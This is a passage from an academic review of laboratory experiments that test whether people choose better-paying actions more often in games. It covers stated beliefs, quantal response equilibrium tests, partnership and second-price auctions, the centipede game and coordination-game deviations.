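### Player 1's choices are harder to explain

Player 1's median beliefs were off by at most about 7 points, and Friedman and Ward could not reject the hypothesis that these beliefs were correct. But she acted on her beliefs less reliably, choosing the better action 64 percent of the time overall. The rate fell from 74 percent in the 80/20 game to 54 percent when U and L paid her only 1.

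Some of player 1's choices also violated monotonicity if we take the payoffs at face value. In the 80/20 game, U is better when L has a probability above 20 percent, but she did not choose U more than half the time until her stated belief in L reached about 35 percent. When U and L paid less than 20, she instead chose U too readily.

Friedman and Ward argue that these are not real violations, because player 1 may value additional points less as her payoff rises. When they fitted a single curve of this kind to all her choices, nearly all the violations disappeared. But the curve is extreme. Each point was a one percent chance of winning $10, so an 80 percent chance should be worth four times as much as a 20 percent chance to anyone who wants the money. Under the fitted curve, it is worth only about 1.3 times as much. Friedman and Ward note that ordinary risk aversion cannot explain this.

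With a curve that flat, a player cares mostly about whether an action pays anything. D pays in seven rounds out of ten if L has a probability of 30 percent, and U pays in nine out of ten if L has a probability of 90 percent. In both cases, player 1's apparent mistakes favoured the action that she expected to pay more often. She may have been giving some weight to how often each action pays, as people do in experiments on learning from experience, though Friedman and Ward did not test this explanation.

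The overall conclusion depends on how these choices are treated. The abstract of a 2020 draft by Friedman and Ward reported "systematic violations of the axioms". In the 2024 version, they reject only the assumption that beliefs are unbiased. The evidence for monotonicity is therefore good for player 2, but for player 1 it depends on replacing the stated payoffs with a curve fitted to the same choices.

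Only player 1's behaviour changed when the experimenters asked for beliefs. In the belief rounds, she chose U 12 percentage points less often in the 80/20 game and 19 points more often in the game where U and L paid 5. Students who played the later rounds without stating beliefs showed no such change. In both games, player 1 moved away from the action that would be best against an opponent who chose by tossing a coin, so the question probably led her to think more about player 2's incentives. She may therefore have held different beliefs when she made her earlier choices.

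Friedman and Ward suggest that both players think first about player 1's large payoff. Player 2 only has to respond to it, but player 1 also has to consider that response. Player 1 took longer to answer, which fits this account. Some extra games provide better evidence because everyone answered comparable questions. In these games, one player had an action that was best whatever the other player did. Students in the role of player 1 gave an average probability of 56 percent that the other player would anticipate that choice, compared with 33 percent among students in the role of player 2. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so the difference must come from playing them.

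### How much of the noise is in beliefs

Across five repetitions of the same game, a student's highest stated belief exceeded her lowest by an average of 23 percentage points. Removing any steady trend in each student's answers reduced this range only slightly.

When a student gave a higher estimate than usual, she was more likely to choose the action that the higher estimate favoured. Careless reporting of a fixed belief would not produce this pattern, so at least part of the variation in her reports came from changes in what she believed.

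This kind of variation can make someone look careless even if she always chooses the action she thinks is best, as players do in noisy belief equilibrium.

To compare the two sources of noise, Friedman and Ward removed one at a time. They first assumed each student always held her median belief for each game but made errors in choosing. Then they used all her stated beliefs but assumed she always chose the best action given each one. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual frequency of a student's choices.

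| Assumption | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed beliefs, errors in choosing | 11 points | 13 points |
| Varying beliefs, no errors in choosing | 11 points | 16 points |
| Coin toss | 36 points | 41 points |

Player 2's figures include four students who almost always chose the worse action given their stated beliefs, perhaps because they had misunderstood the game. Without them, the errors are 10 points with fixed beliefs and 9 with varying beliefs. Friedman and Ward still conclude, in the abstract of their 2025 version, that noise in beliefs matters as much as noise in choosing.

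A quantal response model has noise only in choices, not in beliefs. If a researcher fits one to games in which beliefs matter, the estimate will count all the randomness as errors in choosing. The fitted model will then predict too many mistakes in a game where one action is always better, because players there don't need to predict what others will do. Noisy belief equilibrium has noise only in beliefs, so it predicts no mistakes in such a game, even though people make some.

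### Payoffs that should not have mattered

Goeree and Louis also asked for beliefs, but their participants played each game several times in a row and saw their opponent's choice after every round. Each round paired people who had not played that game together before. The computer randomly selected either their choice or their prediction for payment, because someone paid for both could insure against a bad outcome by predicting it.

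Their five versions of matching pennies all start from this game, in which Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column chooses A | Column chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses A | 20, 10 | 10, 60 |
| Row chooses B | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

The other versions add 40 to some or all of the payoffs. For example, Row might earn 40 more whenever Column chooses A, which leaves the difference in payoff between Row's own two actions unchanged. In every version, Row earns 10 more by matching Column's choice. Column earns 50 more by choosing B if Row chooses A, and 10 more by choosing A if Row chooses B. In the only Nash equilibrium, Row chooses A one time in six and Column chooses A half the time.

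Goeree and Louis compared the versions in pairs and found that choices differed significantly in seven of the ten pairs and beliefs in eight. Nash equilibrium, logit quantal response and level-k all predict no differences. Adding 40 to every payoff had no significant effect on choices or beliefs. The changes that affected them made some outcomes look better than others.

Beliefs were wrong in all five versions, but on average they ranked the actions correctly, as Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium requires. Row chose A between 17 and 50 percent of the time, and Column chose it less than half the time. On average, Row expected Column to choose A less than half the time, and Column expected Row to choose it more than 17 percent of the time.

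Row chose the better action given her stated belief in 55 to 61 percent of rounds, depending on the version, and Column did so in 66 to 75 percent. The difference may reflect how many points each player stood to lose by choosing the wrong action. If Row thought Column would choose A 40 percent of the time, the wrong action earned her only 2 points less on average, whereas if Column thought Row would choose A a third of the time, it earned her 10 points less.

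### When people hold different beliefs

With three actions, people's beliefs can support several rankings of them. Goeree and Louis used two games in which both players choose Red, Blue or Yellow and face the same payoffs. Each cell gives a player's payoff in the first game, then in the second.

| Own action | Opponent chooses Red | Opponent chooses Blue | Opponent chooses Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
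| Red | 80 / 75 | 30 / 5 | 20 / 190 |
| Blue | 160 / 155 | 30 / 5 | 10 / 180 |
| Yellow | 10 / 5 | 40 / 15 | 30 / 200 |

Again, the second game differs from the first only by constants. For example, each action pays 5 less against Red. Both games have a single Nash equilibrium, in which everyone chooses Yellow. A roughly even mixture of Blue and Yellow always pays more on average than Red. Once nobody chooses Red, Yellow pays more than Blue.

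But each game has four M equilibria. In the first game, people mostly played the one furthest from Nash equilibrium, in which Blue is the most common choice and Yellow the least common. Their average beliefs supported that ranking. In the second game, average choices did not fall within any of the four.

Goeree and Louis then sorted the stated beliefs in the second game into seven groups of similar beliefs. In five of the groups, people's average choices ranked the actions in the same order, or very nearly the same order, as the payoffs they expected given their beliefs. People apparently held different beliefs and acted on them. But the logit equilibrium that best fitted the pooled choices had a sensitivity of zero, which means that payoffs had no effect on the choices it predicted.

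Goeree and Louis also fitted a model in which only the ranking of payoffs matters. Its estimates imply that people in both games chose the action they ranked first about 65 percent of the time, the second about 25 percent and the third about 10 percent. The model fitted much better than the logit equilibrium, but it had an advantage because Goeree and Louis matched each person to whichever equilibrium was closest to her choices.

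The two groups whose choices did not fit their beliefs in the second game may have cared about their opponents' earnings. When Goeree and Louis allowed for this, every group's choices matched its beliefs in both games. But as with player 1's curve in Friedman and Ward's experiment, a researcher who can adjust the payoffs after seeing the choices is more likely to find monotonicity.

In a third game, 62 percent of choices fell in a region that contains no logit equilibrium. A fourth game had many Nash equilibria but only one symmetric M equilibrium, which contained nearly all the choices. The fourth game was an easier test because Red never paid less than either of the other two actions, and most people chose it.

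### What best-response rates can and cannot refute

Many experimenters report only how often people choose the best action given their stated beliefs. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker had people play 14 games with three actions each and predict their opponents' choices. On average, people failed to choose the best action given their own predictions in almost half of the games. Goeree and Louis put the usual rate of best responses in such games at between 45 and 75 percent, citing studies that include Rey-Biel's *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games* (2009). Friedman and Ward give a rate of 75 percent for Nyarko and Schotter's 2002 matching-pennies experiment.

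| Experiment | Actions per player | Best responses to stated beliefs | Rate if people chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Friedman and Ward, player 1 | 2 | 64% | 50% |
| Friedman and Ward, player 2 | 2 | 85% | 50% |
| Goeree and Louis, Row | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Goeree and Louis, Column | 2 | 72% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | just over half | 33% |

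If stated beliefs are accurate, these rates contradict maximization, which requires 100 percent, but they are consistent with monotonicity. Someone who chooses the best of three actions 50 percent of the time, the second best 30 percent and the worst 20 percent satisfies monotonicity. Errors in stating beliefs also lower the rates. Suppose player 1 in the 80/20 game believes that L has a probability of 25 percent but reports 15 percent. Choosing U maximizes player 1's expected payoff under the actual belief, but the experimenter will record a mistake.

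A best-response rate above chance does not establish monotonicity either, because the average can be above chance even when people favour a worse action in some games. If people best respond 80 percent of the time in half of a set of three-action games and 25 percent of the time in the other half, the average is 52.5 percent, compared with one-third by chance. But in the second half, people must choose some other action more often than the best one.

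Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that people's predictions showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices did, as if they paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when predicting than when playing. In the 2004 version of the paper, they report that a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that predictions and choices were consistent, even after allowing for noise. They also varied the order of the tasks and found that asking for beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on later choices.

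In the 80/20 game, for example, a player might choose U because it is the best response to an opponent who chooses L and R with equal probability. When asked to predict her opponent's choice, she might then realize that player 2 will expect U and choose R, and so give L a 10 percent chance. Under that belief, the expected payoff is 18 from D and 8 from U. If most people behaved this way, their choices would violate monotonicity under their stated beliefs, although each choice would be the best response to the simpler belief they held while playing.

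## Experiments that compare choices with actual payoffs

Researchers don't need to ask people about their beliefs to test whether they choose better-paying actions more often. They record everyone's choices, calculate each action's average payoff against the opponents' recorded choices, and check whether the more common actions also paid more. If they did not, the test does not show why.

### Estimating payoffs from what opponents did

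In the 80/20 game, player 1 earns 80 if she plays U against L, 20 if she plays D against R, and nothing otherwise. If player 2 chooses L in 30 of 100 rounds, player 1's estimated average payoff is 24 from U and 14 from D, so she passes the test if she chose U more often than D.

Researchers can be much less certain which action pays more when the two pay nearly the same. If player 2 chooses L in 22 of 100 rounds, U appears to pay 2 points more than D. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the true frequency of L runs from 14 to 30 percent, so U could pay anything from 6 points less than D to 10 points more. Even if the true frequency is 22 percent, D would look better in more than a quarter of samples of 100 rounds. A researcher would need about 1,650 rounds to distinguish 22 percent from 20 percent, where U and D pay the same.

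It is harder to test whether people choose better-paying actions more often in large games. Velez and Brown point out that it is easy to find two actions that people clearly use with different frequencies, but the payoff of each depends on everything the opponents do. An auction with 451 possible bids also has more than 100,000 pairs of bids to compare. Researchers therefore often use a weaker test, such as whether the actions people chose paid more on average than the ones they did not choose.

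People can pass that weaker test and still violate monotonicity. Suppose three actions pay 10, 9 and 0, and people choose them 30, 60 and 10 percent of the time. The chosen actions pay more on average than the unchosen ones (8.4 versus 5.3), but people choose the second-best action twice as often as the best.

### Pooling people and pooling rounds

Researchers seldom have enough choices from one person, so they combine the choices of many. This is harmless if everyone faces the same expected payoffs. For example, if U pays more than D, and one person chooses U 90 percent of the time and another 55 percent, their average is 72.5 percent. An average of numbers above one half is always above one half, so if each person satisfies monotonicity, the group does too.

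Pooling rounds with different payoffs can make choices appear to violate payoff monotonicity even if no player violated it in any round. Suppose L occurs 10 percent of the time in the first 100 rounds of the 80/20 game and 40 percent of the time in the next 100.

| Rounds | L chosen | U pays | D pays | U chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 10% | 8 | 18 | 45% |
| Next 100 | 40% | 32 | 12 | 51% |
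| All 200 | 25% | 20 | 15 | 48% |

Player 1 chooses the better action more often in each half. But over all 200 rounds, she chooses U less often than D, even though U's average payoff is 5 points higher. Opponents who learn during an experiment can easily produce shifts like this one.

### Comparing behaviour across games

Haile and colleagues suggested testing quantal response equilibrium (QRE) by changing the payoffs of a game and checking whether choices move in the direction QRE predicts. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2018) turned this suggestion into a formal statistical test. The test uses a condition called cyclic monotonicity, which holds under QRE for any distribution of errors, as long as the distribution stays the same from game to game.

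Suppose a person chooses her probabilities to maximize her expected payoff minus a cost C that depends only on the probabilities. Models with added payoff shocks lead to the same behaviour. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be her probabilities in two games, and π₁ and π₂ the expected payoffs. In the first game, σ₁ must do at least as well as σ₂ would have done:

Σ π₁(a)σ₁(a) − C(σ₁) ≥ Σ π₁(a)σ₂(a) − C(σ₂).

In the second game, σ₂ must do at least as well as σ₁. Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves

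Σ [π₂(a) − π₁(a)] × [σ₂(a) − σ₁(a)] ≥ 0.

With two actions, any probability that one gains the other loses. If d₁ and d₂ are U's payoff advantage over D in the two games, the condition becomes

(d₂ − d₁) × [σ₂(U) − σ₁(U)] ≥ 0.

A larger advantage for U therefore cannot make her choose U less often. Checking every pair of games is enough when there are two actions, but with three or more actions, cycles of three or more games can impose further restrictions.

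Cyclic monotonicity is a form of responsiveness, so it does not restrict how a person ranks her actions within a game. Someone who chose the worse of two actions 70 percent of the time in every game could satisfy it.

### Four card games

Melo and colleagues tested the condition on 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. In each game, two players choose card 1, card 2 or a joker. In the first game, Row wins 30 points if one player picks card 1 and the other card 2, or if both pick the joker, and otherwise earns 10. Column earns 10 when Row wins and 30 otherwise. The other games change only Row's payoffs:

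- In the second game, two jokers pay Row 55.
- In the third, two matching number cards pay Row 25.
- In the fourth, two 1s pay Row 20.

Each student played 40 rounds, some in each role, against randomly chosen opponents. Melo and colleagues report the pooled frequencies, which are enough to calculate what each card paid.

| Game and role | Card 1: chosen, payoff | Card 2: chosen, payoff | Joker: chosen, payoff | Same ranking? |
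|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Row | 27%, 16.2 | 35%, 16.5 | 38%, 17.3 | Yes |
| 2, Row | 25%, 18.8 | 30%, 17.2 | 44%, 19.1 | No |
| 3, Row | 34%, 20.3 | 46%, 20.0 | 20%, 18.4 | No |
| 4, Row | 47%, 17.8 | 22%, 19.7 | 31%, 17.3 | No |
| 1, Column | 33%, 23.0 | 31%, 24.5 | 37%, 22.4 | No |
| 2, Column | 36%, 23.9 | 44%, 24.9 | 20%, 21.2 | Yes |
| 3, Column | 26%, 20.7 | 32%, 23.2 | 42%, 26.1 | Yes |
| 4, Column | 49%, 25.6 | 15%, 20.5 | 37%, 23.9 | Yes |

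In the first game, the lower a card's payoff, the more often Column chose it, but this may be chance. If the three sessions were equally large, those figures are based on about 480 choices, and a gap of six percentage points between two cards is within the margin of error. Row's mistake in the third game involves two cards whose payoffs differ by a third of a point.

The fourth game is harder to dismiss because Row chose card 2 least, even though it was Row's best card by almost 2 points. Row's behaviour also changed in the wrong direction between the first game and the fourth. Row chose card 2 13 percentage points less often although its payoff rose by 3.2 points, while card 1's frequency rose by 20 percentage points on a payoff increase of only 1.7. The joker's payoff hardly changed. The sum in the cyclic monotonicity condition is therefore about −0.09, when it should be at least zero.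 The experimenters had raised the payoff Row got when both players chose card 1, and Row may have been drawn to that card without noticing that card 2 did even better against an opponent who often played 1.

With everyone pooled, the formal test also rejected QRE at the 5 percent level. The test statistic was 68.2, far above the critical value of 30.0. The entire statistic came from Row's choices, because Column's choices satisfied all 20 inequalities that applied to them.

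When Melo and colleagues tested each student separately, they rejected QRE for 29 of the 96 at the 5 percent level and for 41 at the 20 percent level. They conclude that QRE is more plausible once people are allowed to differ. But if everyone plays the same games at the same payoffs, differences in how people err cannot produce the pooled rejection, because the condition is linear in the choice probabilities. If each person satisfies it, their average does too. In this experiment, however, different groups of students played different games, so the mix of people changed from game to game, which could have produced violations in the pooled data.

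The individual results are also weaker evidence for QRE than they may seem. In two of the three sessions, students played only two of the four games, so there is only one comparison per role, based on about ten choices in each game. With so few choices, a test will miss many real violations. Melo and colleagues checked in simulations that their test could detect violations, but their smallest simulated data set had 1,000 rounds.

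In a later experiment with more choices per person, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (*Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, 2024) had 50 people in each role of a matching-pennies game make about 200 choices each as the payoffs varied. Under conventional assumptions about errors and attitudes to risk, they rejected quantal response for 70 percent of participants. The share fell to 30 percent when they instead estimated from the data how people valued money and how errors were distributed.

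Some of the extra flexibility allows behaviour that violates payoff monotonicity. On average, participants' errors favoured the action at the top of the screen. Someone with this bias can respond to every change in payoffs and still choose the top action more often when the bottom one pays slightly more. The experiment therefore supports responsiveness more than it supports monotonicity.

### Auctions between partners

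When two people own something together and want to end the arrangement, one can buy the other out. Brown and Velez (2020), in *Empirical bias and efficiency of alpha-auctions*, studied three auctions for this purpose with 246 students at Texas A&M University. Both partners bid, and the higher bidder takes the item and pays the other. The price is the winner's bid in one auction, the loser's bid in another and the average of the two bids in the third.

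In one version, one partner valued the item at 200 points more than the alternative and the other valued it at 240 points more, and both knew this. At any price from 100 to 120, each partner gets at least half of what the item is worth to her. Every price in this range is a Nash equilibrium outcome under both the winner's-bid and the loser's-bid rule, so Nash equilibrium does not predict that the two rules will favour different partners.

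Weak payoff monotonicity predicts different prices under the two rules. Suppose the winner's bid sets the price and the partner who values the item more bids 115. The other partner receives 115 with any bid up to that amount, but if her partner bids less than expected, a high bid could leave her buying the item at a bad price. Lower bids are at least as good for her as higher ones, so she must use them at least as often. Her partner can then win with a lower bid much of the time. If monotone play approaches an equilibrium, the price should end up in roughly the lowest third of the range. Under the loser's-bid rule, a similar argument puts the price in the highest third.

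The earnings were consistent with this argument. Brown and Velez measured each partner's earnings above the amount she could guarantee herself, as a share of the surplus available to the pair.

| Auction | Partner with the higher value | Partner with the lower value |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's bid | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Average bid | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Loser's bid | −0.03 | 0.34 |

Each student played both roles, and 134 of the 164 students in the winner's-bid and loser's-bid auctions earned more in the role that the auction favours in theory. This supports a consequence of weak monotonicity, but Brown and Velez note that older refinements of Nash equilibrium, which rule out weakly dominated bids altogether, predict a bias in the same direction.

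For a more direct check, they calculated what every possible bid would have paid on average against the bids students in the other role made in the same round. In all 12 sessions, the bids students made had higher expected payoffs than the bids they did not make. In the winner's-bid auction, about 45 percent of the bids by partners with the higher value were among the best-paying 5 percent of possible bids.

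For a given expected payoff, the odds that a student chose a bid were nearly six times as high if the bid was a multiple of five. A student who bids 105 far more often than 104 when 104 pays slightly more violates monotonicity, but she loses very little. The experiment is good evidence that people's bids tend to have high payoffs, but it doesn't show how well people rank bids that pay almost the same.

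### Second-price auctions and the pivotal mechanism

In games with a dominant strategy, a researcher can look for violations without estimating any payoffs. *Empirical strategy-proofness* (Velez and Brown, 2019) reanalysed several experiments with such games. In all 30 sessions with enough data, the actions people played had higher expected payoffs than those they did not play. This remained true in 28 sessions after Velez and Brown excluded every choice of a dominant strategy, so people also tended to avoid mistakes that would have lowered their payoffs more.

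Clear violations also appeared, including one in an experiment by Timothy Cason and co-authors on the pivotal mechanism. Each player had two dominant strategies, which must always pay the same because each is always at least as good as the other. Column players used them about equally often, 36 and 38 percent of the time, but Row players used one 51 percent of the time and the other only 19 percent. The Row players' choices break the rule that people choose equally good actions equally often, but not the looser version of monotonicity that leaves ties unrestricted.

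In the other violation, people favour a worse action. James Andreoni and co-authors ran second-price auctions with four bidders. When bidders knew each other's values, those with low values often bid close to the highest value in the group. Suppose the item is worth 80 to one bidder and 40 to the bidder with the next-highest value. If the first bids 80, the second earns nothing whether she bids 40 or 75. If the first bids 60 and the second bids 75, she wins the item at a price of 60 and loses 20. Bidding 75 never pays her more than bidding 40 and sometimes pays less, so under weak monotonicity she should not favour it.

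Andreoni and co-authors suggest spite, since a bid of 75 makes the winner pay 35 more. Bidders did not behave this way when they knew only their own values, so Velez and Brown think a general taste for harming others is an unlikely explanation. But a bidder who does not know the highest value risks winning at a loss if she bids too high, so people may act on spite only when it costs them almost nothing.

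In the last 25 rounds, the person who valued the item most won it at a price equal to the second-highest value in 74 percent of auctions with private values, but in only 38 percent with known values. The average gap between the price and the second-highest value was 1.2 points with private values and 8.7 with known values. Yet in the later rounds with known values, about 95 percent of bids were best responses to what the others had bid. Bidders gave up almost no earnings, even though the frequencies of their bids did not follow the order that weak monotonicity requires.

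### Stopping too early in the centipede game

Players in the centipede game may pass too rarely against real opponents, even though they pass more often than Nash equilibrium predicts. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2025) calculated the expected payoff of each stopping point from the choices people made in a 12-turn version by Rosemarie Nagel and Fang Fang Tang. Players stopped earlier than those payoffs justified, and Compte finds the same bias in other centipede data.

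Compte approximates the game with a pot that grows by about 41 percent at each turn. The player who stops first takes 80 percent of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. If the pot is 100, a player who stops gets 80. If she passes and her opponent stops, she gets 20 percent of 141, or 28. If her opponent passes too, she can stop at her next turn and get 80 percent of 200, or 160. Passing therefore pays more on average unless her opponent is more than about 61 percent likely to stop next.

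Players may still have reasons for stopping. A cautious player may value 160 at less than twice as much as 80. If she values earnings at their square root, passing is worthwhile only when her opponent has less than about a 50 percent chance of stopping next. Compte mentions risk aversion and regret as possible explanations. Players may also overestimate how soon others will stop, and we cannot distinguish this mistake from caution by looking at choices alone.

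More experience might lead players to stop later. But Compte also argues that players in such games may never reach equilibrium, even with experience. If everyone became very good at responding to recent play, each would try to stop just before the other, and the pot would shrink until waiting became attractive again. In his simulations, play then cycles instead of settling down, so the payoffs people are trying to learn keep changing.

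### A contest between five equilibrium concepts

In 2008 Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura compared five theories of how often people choose each action in two-by-two games whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed. They ran 12 such games with 108 groups of eight people, and each group played for 200 rounds. Two of the theories were Nash equilibrium and QRE. The other three assume that people follow simple rules for using experience, rather than making errors in responding to payoffs as in QRE.

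In an action-sampling equilibrium, a player looks at a few of her opponent's past choices and takes the action that does best against them. In a payoff-sampling equilibrium, which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 1998, she samples a few past payoffs from each of her own actions and takes the action with the larger total. Play is in equilibrium when players following the rule choose each action as often as it was chosen in the play they sampled. Payoff sampling applies the idea of reliance on small samples to games, so it too can lead players to choose the worse-paying action more often when the better action's advantage depends on a rare event.

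Impulse balance equilibrium, which Selten developed with co-authors, is based on regret. If the other action would have paid more in a round, the player feels an impulse towards it equal to the extra payoff she missed. In equilibrium, the average impulses towards the two actions are equal.

In the 80/20 game, let q be the probability of U and p the probability of L. Player 1 misses 20 when she plays U against R, and 80 when she plays D against L. Her impulses balance when

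20q(1 − p) = 80(1 − q)p.

Player 2 misses 20 when she plays L against U or R against D, so hers balance when

20pq = 20(1 − p)(1 − q).

The second equation simplifies to p = 1 − q, and the first then gives q = 2/3 and p = 1/3. The first equation also implies that the ratio of q to 1 − q equals the ratio of 80p to 20(1 − p), so Player 1 chooses U and D in proportion to their expected payoffs, which is a payoff-monotone rule.

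| Theory | Probability of U | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |
| Logit QRE with λ = 0.1 | 72% | 29% |
| Action sampling, three draws | 64% | 29% |
| Payoff sampling, three draws | 62% | 28% |
| Impulse balance | 67% | 33% |

The four alternatives to Nash equilibrium all lie fairly close together inside the payoff-monotone region of this game. We would learn a good deal about how people respond to payoffs from data that favoured one of them over the others, but not whether people choose the better action more often in this game.

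Impulse balance can violate monotonicity in other games because it counts losses double, where a loss is any shortfall from the most a player can guarantee herself with a single action. Suppose one action pays 30 against L and nothing against R, and another pays 10 against L and 20 against R. The most she can guarantee is 10, by choosing the second action. If L occurs 55 percent of the time, the first action pays 16.5 on average and the second 14.5. But impulse balance counts the first action's possible shortfall from 10 double, so it predicts that the player chooses the second action 55 percent of the time.

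Selten and Chmura reported that impulse balance fitted their data best, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash equilibrium. In 2011 Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree reanalysed the data and corrected calculation errors. Nash equilibrium still did clearly worst, but the other four theories did about equally well. They also argued that impulse balance had an advantage because it was the only one of the four with loss aversion built in. When they added loss aversion to the other three and used data from earlier experiments, all three did better than impulse balance. Selten and Chmura replied with Sebastian Goerg, but Nash equilibrium came last in both sides' results.

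## Whether mistakes become rarer when they cost more

If people choose worse actions because of random error, they should do so less often when they lose more by it. If the cause is a bias, such as a false belief or a fondness for one action, they may keep choosing worse actions even when the losses are large. Payoff monotonicity does not clearly distinguish these causes, because it depends only on which action people choose more often. Error rates can fall steeply without affecting it, and a bias can lead to violations even when people respond strongly to larger losses.

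### One choice under three kinds of error

In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020), groups of 20 people repeatedly chose between red and blue. Ninety-six percent of decisions were best responses to what others had chosen in the previous round. Fitting a logit rule to the choices gave a sensitivity λ of 1.5 per money unit. Under this rule, the odds of choosing the better action grow exponentially with its payoff advantage.

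Suppose blue pays more than red. The table shows how often a person would choose red by mistake if she erred at a constant rate of 4 percent, if she followed the logit rule, and if she followed the logit rule but always overvalued red by 2 units.

| Cost of choosing red | Constant error | Logit error | Logit error with a bias towards red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4% | 18% | 82% |
| 3 units | 4% | 1% | 18% |
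| 5 units | 4% | 0.1% | 1% |

Only the biased person violates payoff monotonicity, and only when the mistake loses her little, although both people make fewer mistakes as the loss grows. A falling error rate is therefore evidence that people respond to payoffs, but to test monotonicity, researchers still have to check which action people choose more often at each size of loss.

The constant error rate satisfies full payoff monotonicity here because there are only two actions. With three, someone who picks at random whenever she errs would choose the second-best and worst actions equally often, which violates full payoff monotonicity but not the weak form.

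Higher payoffs can also make a biased choice more common. In the level-k example from the 80/20 game, player 1 expects 40 from U and 10 from D, although D pays more. If she follows the logit rule with λ = 0.02, she chooses U 65 percent of the time. If the experimenter multiplies every payoff by ten, she chooses U 99.8 percent of the time. Her mistake now costs ten times as much, but she makes it more often because higher stakes make her follow her false belief more closely.

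### Deviations in coordination games

In Mäs and Helbing's main experiment, 20 people formed a circle in which each had four neighbours. In each of 150 rounds, they earned one unit for every neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their assigned colour, which was red for half of them and blue for the other half. They knew what their neighbours had chosen in the previous round, but not what their neighbours earned.

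If everyone starts with her bonus colour, each person matches two of her four neighbours. With a bonus of 1, she earns 3 and would earn 2 by switching, so switching by mistake costs her 1 unit. With a bonus of 3, the same mistake costs her 3 units. All three groups with the small bonus soon settled on a single colour, while all three with the large bonus stayed mixed. The logit model predicted both results, whereas a model without errors predicted that every group would stay mixed.

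These group outcomes show that mistakes matter, but they are weak evidence that mistakes depend on their cost. With the small bonus, two well-placed mistakes are enough to make the neighbours switch, then their neighbours, and so on round the circle. A constant error rate of 4 percent would probably have started this spread too. With the large bonus, the same two mistakes would have died out. Individual choices are better evidence, because the share of people choosing each colour closely followed the payoff difference.

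*A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) reports the same pattern from an experiment on networks. Again, 96 percent of decisions were best responses to the previous round, and deviations were less frequent when they cost more. According to *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017), Mäs and Nax also found significantly fewer deviations when the best response was the option a person preferred.

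The second finding is hard to interpret because the option a person prefers usually also pays her more. Someone who deviates from an option she dislikes may be making a mistake that loses her little, or she may be holding out for a better outcome.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, tried to separate these explanations. The 240 participants played in sets of twenty, each divided into groups A and B, and chose between actions a and b for 200 rounds. Everyone did better by choosing what most others chose, but group A preferred to coordinate on a and group B on b. The three versions of the game had different group sizes and payoffs. Participants deviated from the best response to the previous round 7.6 percent of the time, and did so less often as the experiment went on.

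The table shows how often each group deviated and what a deviation would have cost a person if everyone else had chosen the best response. Actual costs varied from round to round.

| Game and best response | Group A: cost, deviations | Group B: cost, deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, action a | 57 points, 2% | 33 points, 21% |
| 2, action a | 58 points, 1% | 29 points, 18% |
| 3, action a | 58 points, 7% | 20 points, 35% |
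| 1, action b | 43 points, 16% | 67 points, 9% |
| 2, action b | 42 points, 79% | 71 points, 5% |
| 3, action b | 42 points, 13% | 80 points, 1% |

In every row, the group with less to lose deviated more from the best response. But it was also the group that disliked the best response, so either the smaller loss or the dislike could explain the results in the table.

Lim and Neary conclude that the logit rule fails. Under that rule, a deviation should become less likely as the best response's payoff rises and more likely as the other action's payoff rises. In their pooled regression, only the best response's payoff had a clear effect in the expected direction, and none of the 12 sessions showed both effects.

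This objection to the logit formula is fair, but the game makes it hard to test. In the first version, each additional person who chooses a adds 3 points to a group A member's payoff from a and subtracts about 2.3 points from their payoff from b. Within one group and for one best response, one payoff therefore always falls in fixed proportion as the other rises. The regression can separate their effects only by comparing groups and actions that also differ in how much people like them.

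People who had just deviated did so again about half the time, compared with 3 or 4 percent of the time for people who had just played a best response. In exit surveys, some said they had deviated to signal that they were unhappy with the current outcome. Someone who gives up a few points in the hope of changing what 19 others do is not making a random mistake, and the action that pays her most in one round may not pay her most over the whole experiment.

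When b was the better action in the second game, members of group A chose the worse action, a, 79 percent of the time, which reverses the predicted ranking. The low overall rate of deviations in that game implies that this situation was rare. Also, b was classed as better using payoffs from the previous round, so members of group A may have been right to choose a if they expected the others to return to it.

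When people have more than two actions to choose from, researchers can see which ones they deviate to. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues ran five sessions of 200 rounds with one hundred people. In each session, two populations of ten bargained over five possible divisions. A pair earned something only if both chose the same division, and nobody knew what the other side would earn.

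More than 90 percent of choices were best responses. Deviations were more common when the best response paid less. For example, one population deviated 11 percent of the time when its best response was the second or third division and 2 percent of the time when it was the fourth, which paid that population more. In 844 of the 1,012 deviations, the player asked for at least as much as the best response would have given.

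This pattern breaks the rule that people choose equally good actions equally often. When everyone on the other side chooses the third division, the other four pay nothing. A player asks for more than the third division in two of these and less in the other two, so people who erred at random would ask for more half the time. In one population, people whose best response was the third division asked for more in 94 percent of their deviations. The best action was still by far the most common, but payoffs in the current round cannot explain how people chose among the others.

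### Changing the cost without changing the best response

*An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* varied the cost of errors more directly. In a two-person coordination game, each player chooses an effort and earns the lower of the two efforts minus c times her own effort, where c is between 0 and 1. The best response is to match the other player's effort whatever the value of c, so changing c does not change the Nash equilibria.

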